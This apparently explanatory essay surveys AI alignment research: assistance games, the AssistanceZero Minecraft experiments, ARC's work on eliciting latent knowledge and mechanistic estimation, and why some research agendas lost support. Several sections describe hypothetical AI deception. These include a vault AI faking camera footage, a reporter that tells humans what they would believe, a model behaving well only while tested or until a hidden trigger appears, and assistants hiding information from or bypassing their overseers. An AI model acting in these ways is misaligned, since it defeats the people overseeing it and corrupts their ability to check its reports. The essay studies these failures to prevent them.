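If the assistant always waits for permission, the human has to guess which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any request is for modern code, and the average rises to 1.75. So under the best strategy, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

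Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring remains optimal if the human has all the machine's information, or if the machine can send her all of it. But giving her only some of the missing information sometimes makes the machine defer less. In one construction, adding a single message to those the machine can send takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

The human gains on average when the machine bypasses her in these games, so a bypass isn't necessarily a failure. But this makes oversight harder, because she can't treat a bypassed switch as a sign that something is wrong. An advanced system would also know far more than it could explain to her, so the conditions that guarantee deference would be hard to meet.

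Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found that a perfectly aligned assistant can even have reasons to hide things from the human:

- The choice of what to hide can tell her something else that the assistant knows.
- Hiding something can lead her to make a choice that reveals her preferences.
- If she makes more mistakes when she has complete information, hiding some of it can make her decision easier.

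The second reason disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly. Emmons and colleagues call the assistant's behavior interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Users of a large neural network don't know its strategy in that sense.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restores deference by making it an explicit objective. The machine has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little unintended impact and, last, doing its task. Nayebi proves that these are enough for the machine to accept correction in a one-round game with partial observation, and extends the guarantees to longer games. Like Carey's shutdown module, this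 approach departs from Russell's idea that deference would follow from uncertainty about what people want.

### Solving a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, with goals such as collecting lemons and at most about ten possible rewards. Standard methods for solving the general version, in which each player sees things the other doesn't, take time that grows doubly exponentially.

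In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) approximately solved a much bigger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The person can see the plan for the house, but the assistant sees only the unfinished building and what the person does. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold air or any of nine materials, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. Both players gain a point when either one places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

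An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Even the best-tuned version completed only 7% of the house. One attempted improvement rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

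AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A single network predicts the plan, the human's next action, the assistant's most promising actions and the points still to come. These predictions guide a tree search, and the network then learns from the search, as in AlphaGo Zero.

A simulated human working alone completed 71% of the house in 200 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, completion rose to 80% and the human took 158 actions. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house itself. In another test, with a better simulated human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. Sixteen real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove similar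 ones.

The project also made some progress on modelling people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Those that built almost optimally predicted real players' actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The most useful ones combined planning with imitation of real players, using recordings of just 18 building sessions by five people.

*AssistanceZero* is good evidence that developers can solve much larger assistance games than before. It doesn't address wrong priors, because every possible house was a grid of blocks and the scoring was exactly right. It also has no off switch and doesn't test whether an assistant that is confident and wrong about what people want would accept correction. A better solver could make such an assistant more dangerous, because the assistant would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

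Limits on computation still apply. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that a human and an assistant play many times, in which only the human sees the relevant facts. They give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. The players will eventually do about 63% as well as the best possible pair of strategies, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable. The guarantee covers total reward, so it doesn't rule out rare disasters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions that a robot can compute as it works, but only for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

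### Can a trained network play the game?

The proofs describe a machine that assigns a probability to each possible reward and chooses the best action given those probabilities. Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming such beliefs into them, and Astral Codex Ten reports the objection that training has no natural place to insert uncertainty about human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related point that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to satisfy a human's preferences, and that getting an AI to do so is an open problem. If a network merely behaved like a deferential player during training, inner alignment would have failed.

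Russell replied that the objection applies only to systems built purely by deep learning. Future systems might combine networks with parts that people can program, and AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, already uses an old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky accepted this for simple goals in artificial environments, but objected that nobody knows whether such training would keep a system on the same goal as it became generally intelligent. He added that developers can specify goals in terms of camera images, or in a world they fully understand, but not in terms of the real objects behind the images.

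*AssistanceZero* supports Russell on the narrower point, because its designers did build predictions of the human's goal into a trained system. But Minecraft is the kind of fully understood world that Yudkowsky had made an exception for. Explicit search through possible plans also helped to train the network, but the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training and let the network choose its moves directly.

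Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how the same approach might train a chatbot. Its messages would be its actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. Fooling the user would then bring no reward, and asking a good question could help. But success could no longer be scored exactly, as it is in Minecraft, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the judge, as a model did in Google DeepMind's debate experiments.

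*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the game to language models with a method called REVOIR. The assistant considers what the user might mean, and a prompted language model predicts how a user with each intention would respond. The assistant can then estimate whether a question is worth asking before it acts. To make the test more realistic, the researchers used simulated users that differed from the assistant's own model of a user. This partly tests what happens when that model is wrong, but a language model simulated the user in both cases, so the two may share mistakes that testing with real people would expose.

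## What must hold at once for eliciting latent knowledge to succeed?

In the file-deletion game, the user had to guess because the assistant knew something she didn't. She would not have to guess if she could ask the assistant and rely on its answer. In its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC looks for a way to make such answers reliable.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it, so an AI system does. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for plans whose footage they would rate highly.

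Some of those plans leave the diamond unprotected and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People would approve them because the footage looks fine. But the predictor could hardly forecast that footage without representing internally that a picture is covering the lens. A model's latent knowledge is the information it uses but doesn't reveal in its output. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find plans that make the footage from all of them look fine.

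The simplest remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train it on plans simple enough for people to know what happened, and hope that its answers stay true for plans people can't follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

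| What happens | Is the diamond there? Direct translator | Is the diamond there? Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it after covering the camera with a picture | No | Yes |

Developers can't use cases like the last one to tell the human simulator from the direct translator, because the people labelling the data would mislabel those cases. If such a case were in the training data, the human simulator would copy the mistake and score better than the direct translator. Researchers have since proved more generally that a training method that depends only on a model's behaviour can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

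### The builder and the breaker

ARC's researchers looked for a better method by playing two roles, builder and breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that method would produce a dishonest reporter. If the builder can't find a flaw in the breaker's situation, ARC drops the method.

One proposal was to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people watching. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. If the operator labels the example, the correct answer is that somebody tampered with the camera. A direct translator gives that answer, but a reporter that imitates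 the observer doesn't.

The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which imitates an observer patient enough to check all 100 weaknesses. It does at least as well as the direct translator on every training example. Later, the AI system attacks the camera through a physical effect in the camera's transistors that no human knows about. Even the patient observer would notice nothing, so the reporter outputs that the diamond is safe.

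The builder could try to close this gap by teaching people more, with help from AI assistants trained through debate or amplification. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest and effective, and still found a counterexample. Training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to learn about the world than any process people can follow. Raising human understanding to the predictor's level could then take far more resources than building the predictor, which would make the method uncompetitive. ELK could therefore remain unsolved even if debate and amplification both work as intended.

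Other proposals penalised features of the reporter's internal workings, such as reliance on late steps in the predictor's calculation. This penalty should favour the direct translator, because the predictor presumably works out that the diamond is gone before it works out what the footage will show. But the breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is can therefore answer earlier than the direct translator, and receives a smaller penalty.

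For ELK to succeed by ARC's standard, all of the following would have to be true:

- The predictor represents the relevant facts in a form that a reporter could translate into human concepts.
- Training produces a direct translator instead of one of the many possible human simulators.
- This happens however the predictor works inside.
- The whole process costs little more than training the predictor alone.

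The middle two are hard to combine with the last, since the methods that rule out more human simulators, such as expanding human knowledge, also take more resources. ARC adopted the worst-case standard because it feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. It also hoped that working through simple imagined cases would be faster than running experiments. But under this standard, a counterexample is weak evidence about how often a method would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought that even some of the simplest approaches would probably play a role in practical alignment work, and other researchers have since developed probes and similar methods for language models.

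ARC spent most of its effort on the first requirement, matching a model's concepts to human ones. It was unsure whether this was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### From reports to explanations

ARC's later plan is to explain why the camera shows a diamond, and then check whether the explanation still applies. This does not require a reporter that answers in words.

The explanations would be heuristic, meaning they can use reasonable but unproven assumptions. Number theorists often argue this way. For example, near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If a number and the number two above it were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 190 times. The real figure is closer to once in 145, partly because the two numbers are always both odd or both even. Adding the structure that the first estimate left out corrects it without a proof.

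ARC believes that every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation of this kind, not much longer than a statement of the fact. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s, as a possible exception. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but ARC's researchers couldn't find any simple reason for it to be true.

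An explanation of a neural network might be as large and as hard for a person to read as the network itself. ARC wants algorithms to use such an explanation in two ways.

In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers first explain the system's good behaviour on data they trust. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) again uses the example of the diamond. If nobody tampered with the camera in the trusted data, the explanation for the footage always includes the diamond being there. If the system later steals the diamond and fakes the footage, the footage looks the same but has a different cause, so the detector raises an alarm.

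Low probability estimation is for failures too rare to appear in tests. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) supposes that developers can test a system only 10,000 times. If they see no disasters, the true rate could still be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Over a billion uses, the first rate would mean about 10,000 disasters and the second would probably mean none. An explanation of the system's behavior might distinguish the two rates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three independent one-in-a-million events coincide. Somebody who knew this could estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply the results. Waiting for the disaster would take about a billion billion tests. If developers could estimate such small risks, they could also train a system to reduce them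 without first seeing the disaster.

### The matching sampling principle

For years ARC had no standard for judging whether an explanation was good enough. It now compares its estimates with sampling, which means running a model on random inputs and averaging the results.

With 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error of sampling is ε² times the variance of the model's output. For 10,000 inputs, ε is 0.01. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of model, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same time:

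(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

The estimator may use an explanation of the model, but only one about as long as the model, because without that limit the explanation could list every answer. An explanation within the limit could still contain the one answer that matters, so ARC also requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions and measures the average error across them.

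ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, an estimator is mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a program almost always outputs 0, but it outputs 1 on the first 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 outputs as 1 and leave the rest at 0, unless it had an explanation for the pattern. This looks perverse for an ordinary program, but the caution suits an AI system that may behave well only because someone is testing it.

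A mechanistic estimator could compete with sampling by using an explanation of which inputs matter. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its true average is 0.49, but a rough analysis suggests 0.5. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can try each of their 1,024 possible patterns once and get the exact average. With time for only 512 runs, it can try half the patterns and assume that the rest average 0.5. It will typically be off by about 0.011, compared with about 0.022 for sampling with the same number of runs.

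*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. The algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description, without ever running the network. The description begins with averages and how pairs of values vary together, and adds more complicated relationships if there is time to track them.

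They proved that for networks of a fixed depth, the algorithm can reach a given high accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose activation function (the rule each neuron applies to its input) is a polynomial. The experiments mostly used a more common function, in networks 256 neurons wide. The algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting they tried.

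The algorithm's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events. Earlier evidence had been weaker. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes methods that beat plain sampling, but according to Matolcsi, ARC's own method did worse than importance sampling, which directs more of the samples towards likely failures.

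Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used the new algorithm to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the algorithm's accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes weights less random. A random network also has no goals or learned skills to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with a much harder step still to come.

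### Winer's five ingredients

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, described how the pieces are supposed to fit together in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself and not for the organisation. Developers would watch a model during training, record each structure as it forms, and give this information to an estimator. The estimator would predict how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the prediction was low enough. Winer lists what this requires and is frank about how far each part has got:

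| Ingredient | Winer's verdict |
|---|---|
| Estimators that predict behaviour from a model's weights | Often far better than sampling, with new lessons from each type of model |
| Tools that find structure during training and pass it to the estimators | Many "half-baked thoughts", and no non-trivial problem that ARC fully understands |
| A way to deal with real-world data | Little concrete work, but now a set of well-defined technical questions |
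| A precise standard of good behaviour to train towards | The most neglected part, with no way to test ideas for years |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Mostly on hold, because nobody can say precisely what it would involve |

The random-network results belong to the first row, which is the easiest to work on separately. Winer thinks ARC could give parts of it to academics who each know one kind of computation. ARC has already opened the random-network problem to the public through its *White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which offers at least $100,000 in prizes.

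The second ingredient would connect those estimators to real AI systems. Winer says that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC wants to watch training because the structure may be impossible to recover afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights hid its workings this well, analysing the finished model would be hopeless.

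Watching training may double the time needed, because finding the explanation could take as long as training the model. *Competing with sampling* treats this as a minor drawback, though a doubling of this kind would have made Christiano pessimistic in 2018. Developers also often continue training an existing model instead of starting from scratch, and if nobody recorded the original training, they might have to repeat it.

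Winer is willing to use sampling for real-world data. Developers can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so they have to observe it. Training has optimised the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world that way. Developers could therefore learn about the inputs from examples while still analysing the model mechanistically.

Anomaly detection, the optional ingredient, is the closest to the original ELK problem. Winer thinks it might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because the cameras were hacked. Without it, the standard of good behaviour would have to make that distinction, and ARC has spent the least time on that standard. ARC could succeed at the other ingredients and estimate accurately how often the camera will show a diamond, but still be unable to tell whether the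 diamond is there.

### Matolcsi's obstacles

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then published three posts explaining why he doubted its plan. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommends these posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi's greatest worry is about what he calls empirical regularities, facts that a model learned from its data but that nothing inside the model explains. If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". The reason lies in American history, so an explanation of the model has to include the connection as a brute fact. But if it can include any regularity as a brute fact, it could also include the fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and a deceptive model would fit that explanation perfectly. Matolcsi noticed that his colleagues often put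 off their hardest questions until they had solved this problem, and he came to think it was where the project was most likely to fail.

At the time, ARC hoped to avoid drawing a sharp line by giving the search for explanations a limited computing budget, which it would use on whatever mattered most. Matolcsi didn't see how to direct the search. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception.

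Explanations that refer to goals cause another problem. Most people who expect to find food in a shop couldn't say how it gets there, but they assume that competent staff have the job of stocking the shelves. An explanation of why the vault's camera shows a diamond might similarly assume that a competent AI system has the goal of making the camera show one. But that explanation would fit a system that fakes the footage as well as it fits one that guards the diamond.

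Anomaly detection also has to tell harmful surprises from harmless ones. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots, which the vault's AI system shoots down with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data, so the detector might raise an alarm. He expected false alarms even when a robber used a new kind of drill, while colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. Nobody could settle the disagreement, because there was no working detector.

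ARC's proposed answer was that tampering is fragile. If the system carries out only half of a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty stand. Half of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi liked this idea but pointed out that it fails if the robber tampers with the cameras, because an honest system that defends only half of them would also leave them disagreeing. ARC had no solution to this case.

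Matolcsi's example against low probability estimation is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model would recognise the correct factors by multiplying them. Any set of test inputs developers could describe would give those factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training. Developers could try to extract the model's own belief about when it will see the factors, but he points out that this is the ELK problem again.

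He put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero. Some of his objections are about gaps that further work might fill. But the RSA-2048 case is a counterexample in ARC's own style, and ARC accepts that it needs a more sophisticated method to handle that case.

### ARC's reply in 2026

A commenter who had just returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, replied that the plan has changed in ways that answer much of this. In 2025, ARC thought it might have to accept some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth about nine pawns. He agreed that this was worrying, because it was unclear why the model's honesty wouldn't be another brute fact. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens within a purely computational system, such as a game of chess, and accepts brute facts only about data from outside.

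The search also doesn't have to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. A trillion-parameter network would get a single explanation of about the same size, built up during training, that covers all the structure the network learned. Details with no structure behind them would need no explanation, and the estimator would compute them given enough time. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to learn, and Christiano hopes to learn roughly the ones the model did.

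He also has an answer to the problem of the well-behaved model. ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the data from which it can derive the model's behaviour. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it.

The reply makes ARC's goal clearer, and it means ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a chess program by saying that the program's behaviour is just a regularity in the data. But Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda "look a lot more ambitious" and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi had asked how ARC would know what to leave unexplained. The new answer is that ARC must explain all learned structure, which it can't yet do even for very small trained networks.

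### Two bets and three conditions

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he said the plan rested on two main bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results. The other is that finding an explanation for a neural network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He gives this bet less than an even chance. People have explained thousands of phenomena they discovered by hand, but training produces far more complicated ones.

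He counts ARC as fully successful only if it meets three conditions. ARC must be able to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods must also work on models trained with real-world data, which requires separating facts about the world from facts about the computation. Finally, the explanations must support estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including answers to questions that sampling could never settle.

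Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving this before AI becomes capable enough to make its researchers unnecessary. Suppose that "very likely" means 0.9 and that the second bet has a probability of 0.4. Both would then pay off with a probability of 0.36. To reach 10% overall, ARC would need about a 0.28 chance of meeting all three conditions in time, given that both bets are right. (The 0.9 and 0.4 are illustrative, not his.)

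None of the three conditions provides a standard of good behaviour or a way to tell a real diamond from a picture of one. Christiano has some ideas for defining "the diamond is there" as the cause of what the cameras normally show, but says they are far from complete. He thinks success would still greatly reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. His 10% is therefore the estimated chance of solving a large part of the alignment problem, and the chance that ARC alone solves all of it would have to be lower.

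Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC set a similar deadline in its 2021 report, when it hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 or at least get a clear sense of why ELK was hard. This time it has a more definite test, which is to explain the networks in *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of trained networks that have fewer than 1,500 parameters each and perform simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano said in 2026 that explaining them would be a huge milestone. In mid-November, ARC's list of posts still had Winer's account from May at the top and included no announcement that anyone at ARC had explained them.

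## Did these proposals lose support because of their structure?

Iterated amplification, debate, assistance games and ELK each have at least one requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet. Surveys of the field suggest that researchers gave up on only one of the four, even though an unmet requirement would be the obvious reason to give up on any of them.

### What happened to each proposal

Hubinger's 2020 comparison covered proposals whether or not anyone was working on them. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) listed organisations and what each was trying to do. In 2023, Gavin Leech indexed every research agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. Arb Research published the index's third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to November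 2025.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Several versions | No entry of its own | Ought has become Elicit | No entry of its own |
| Debate | One version | DeepMind | DeepMind, Anthropic and New York University | Google DeepMind and UK AISI |
| Assistance games | Not included | CHAI, at Berkeley | CHAI, under "reward learning" | Russell, Dragan and others |
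| ELK | Did not exist yet | ARC | ARC, working on formal explanations | ARC, plus a larger group studying current models |

Amplification lost support early. In Larsen and Lifland's table, the closest work to it was at Ought, whose ten employees wanted to supervise how a model works rather than only its results. Hubinger was also studying how to train a model to imitate HCH, the ideal version of amplification. By 2023 most of Ought's former staff had moved to Elicit. In a similar proposal, recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Leech reported that it was "supposedly not dead" because OpenAI planned to use it. Arb Research's 2025 list of ways to have AI help with alignment includes debate and weak-to-strong generalisation but not amplification.

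Work on debate continued after it moved between organisations. Irving was working on it at DeepMind in 2022, and by 2025 researchers were working on it both there and at UK AISI. In 2026 Google DeepMind trained models to debate, and Irving helped to found Resolution.

Assistance games never spread far beyond Berkeley and its collaborators, but researchers still work on them. The 2025 survey lists five recent papers under *Assistance games, assistive agents*. One of them is about helping people without inferring their rewards, an approach that drops the central idea of the original game.

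Work on ELK split into two areas, ARC's *Heuristic explanations* and extracting latent knowledge from existing models. For 2025, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people were working on the first and 20 to 40 on the second. ARC had three researchers in 2022, and they put some of their effort into testing whether language models could seek power.

These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and warns that an omission is not strong evidence against anyone's relevance. AE Studio, a company in the survey, complained that its entry listed three paper titles that did not exist, which have since been corrected. Amplification's absence from one survey would therefore be weak evidence that organised work on it had stopped. The evidence is stronger because amplification is absent from two surveys and Ought changed direction.

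A proposal can also lose prominence without losing researchers. Arb Research thinks the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, a group that stayed the same size would lose about two-fifths of its share of the field in three years. Leech wrote in 2023 that the active agendas had "changed completely" in five years, but his index still included debate, reward learning and ARC's research.

### The case for blaming structure

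When researchers repaired one part of a proposal, they often made another part harder. Christiano stopped relying on perfect imitation, but then needed overseers who could understand a model's reasoning. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments but loses the protection of cross-examination. ARC's newer account of what it must explain answers some of Matolcsi's objections by making the early steps more ambitious. Years of progress on the parts could therefore leave a complete solution about as likely as before.

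A full solution may also depend on one claim that nobody can check in advance. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, which summarises a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, identifies such a claim for debate. The claim is that as debaters become extremely skilled, their best strategy is to make valid arguments for true conclusions. If this is true, a powerful debate system can answer questions safely, barring other problems, but otherwise debate adds no guarantee of safety.

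Proposals that share components can also lose credibility together. Seven of Hubinger's eleven proposals combine a recursive oversight method (amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling) with a technique for keeping the model well behaved in unfamiliar situations. Two more combine such a technique with a simpler form of training.

Some of the seven rely on transparency tools, others on intermittent checks by a competent overseer, and others on relaxed adversarial training, which penalises a model for how it would behave in situations that the trainers can describe but not produce. But Larsen and Lifland point out that all eleven proposals depend on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to deal with deception. Anyone who concluded that people could never read a model's aims from its internals would have a reason to doubt all eleven.

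Debate outlasted amplification, whereas we would expect the seven recursive proposals to have declined together if this kind of doubt had driven researchers away. We would also expect interpretability to have declined, but Leech guessed that about 80 people were working on the most ambitious kind in 2023, and Arb Research put its nearest equivalent at 100 to 200 in 2025. A gap shared by many plans can attract researchers, because closing it helps all of the plans. Larsen, for example, was excited about ELK in 2022 partly because a working reporter would reveal deceptive thoughts, which the other proposals had no way to do.

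### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the broadest argument that these proposals share a weakness. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that aiming an advanced AI at anything at all looked harder to him than deciding where to aim it. His follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), reviews about a dozen research programmes and argues that most don't address how to aim an AI at all.

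He expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly start to work far outside the situations it met in training but its alignment does not. His main example is humans, whom evolution selected for having descendants but who invented birth control once they became intelligent enough.

ELK is the only one of the four proposals that Soares discusses separately. He imagines developers training a reporter alongside an AI system so they can catch the system's first deceptive thoughts and train them away. But after the turn, the system may gain abilities from somewhere other than training, much as human technology accumulated in culture rather than genes. Further training might then be too slow to correct the system.

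The system might also invent concepts that the reporter can't translate. Soares compares this to researchers scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The researchers might learn to decode vision very well, then find their tools useless when one species starts doing abstract mathematics. If the reporter did keep up with the system, it would have gone through a sharp left turn too, and the developers would need a reason to trust it.

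ARC's researchers replied that this was too vague to help them. They wanted Soares to describe a computation on which ELK would fail. They regularly write down specific ways a system's abilities could extend beyond its training, such as following longer chains of logic or continuing to learn by trial and error after deployment, and then look for cases where a proposed solution would fail. They had found real problems, but none that looked fatal. They also update the reporter at every small step of training, so it would not have to decode a finished alien mind from scratch.

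Soares's defenders answered that describing the danger precisely may be the hardest part of the problem. If so, a team that works only on failures it can already describe will keep missing the danger. ARC's researchers replied that a real pattern should show up in particular cases, and that nobody had produced such a case.

Other researchers whom Soares had criticised mostly rejected his premise. One thought the sharp left turn unlikely and worked on the futures he expected, while accepting that his methods would do little if the turn happened. Another gave Soares's view about a 20% chance of being right. One of the people behind a proposal for truthful AI said it was never meant as a plan for alignment, though Soares had judged it as one.

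Soares's argument doesn't explain the history well, though he may be right about the sharp left turn. Most of the people he was addressing didn't accept the argument, and by Arb Research's count, more people were working on extracting latent knowledge in 2025 than had worked at ARC in 2022. Soares also didn't recommend giving up on ambitious plans. He wrote that if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas, each addressing the central problem, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even if he doubted every agenda.

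### Four other explanations

Large language models changed which ideas researchers could test. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner called aligning superhuman systems a machine learning problem that people could do "real science" on as models advanced. Stuart Armstrong, who was working on how an AI should extend human values to new situations, told Soares that philosophy and mathematics had reached their limit for the moment and that he now needed experiments.

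Debate benefited from this change because researchers could now use models that argue fluently. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, asked people to judge disputed factual claims. Debate beat advice from a single AI by 10.0% on claims about COVID-19 and by 3.8% on claims about the climate. Researchers can measure this benefit even though it falls well short of a guarantee.

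To distinguish this explanation from the structural one, we can look for a proposal that became easier to test while its main theoretical problem remained unsolved. If structure determined support, researchers should have avoided such a proposal until somebody solved the problem. Debate is such a proposal, and experiments on it have multiplied even though the problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved. Amplification favors the structural explanation, because it lost support even after researchers had tested parts of it by 2021.

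People and money also moved. In 2023 OpenAI had a Superalignment team of about 30 people and had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. The team's plans included recursive reward modelling. By 2025, according to Arb Research, the team had no named successor and OpenAI had no public alignment agenda.

If a proposal fades after its main advocate leaves and nobody has raised a new objection, the departure explains the decline better than the proposal's structure does. Google DeepMind continued to work on debate after Irving left, so debate did not depend on him. Amplification lost both of its main supporters when Christiano turned to ELK and Ought turned to Elicit, but Ought's experiments had already given disappointing results. It is hard to say whether better results would have kept Ought working on amplification.

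Commercial pressure may also have reduced support for these proposals, because companies need methods they can use in their next model. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on adjusting the output of existing models. Its entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a similar preference for simple tools with "immediate, measurable impact" over a complete account of how a model works.

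If commercial incentives were the main reason these proposals lost support, that support should have lasted longer among researchers outside companies. It did last at Berkeley, ARC and UK AISI. But debate also survived at Google DeepMind, and amplification disappeared from non-profit research as well as from companies.

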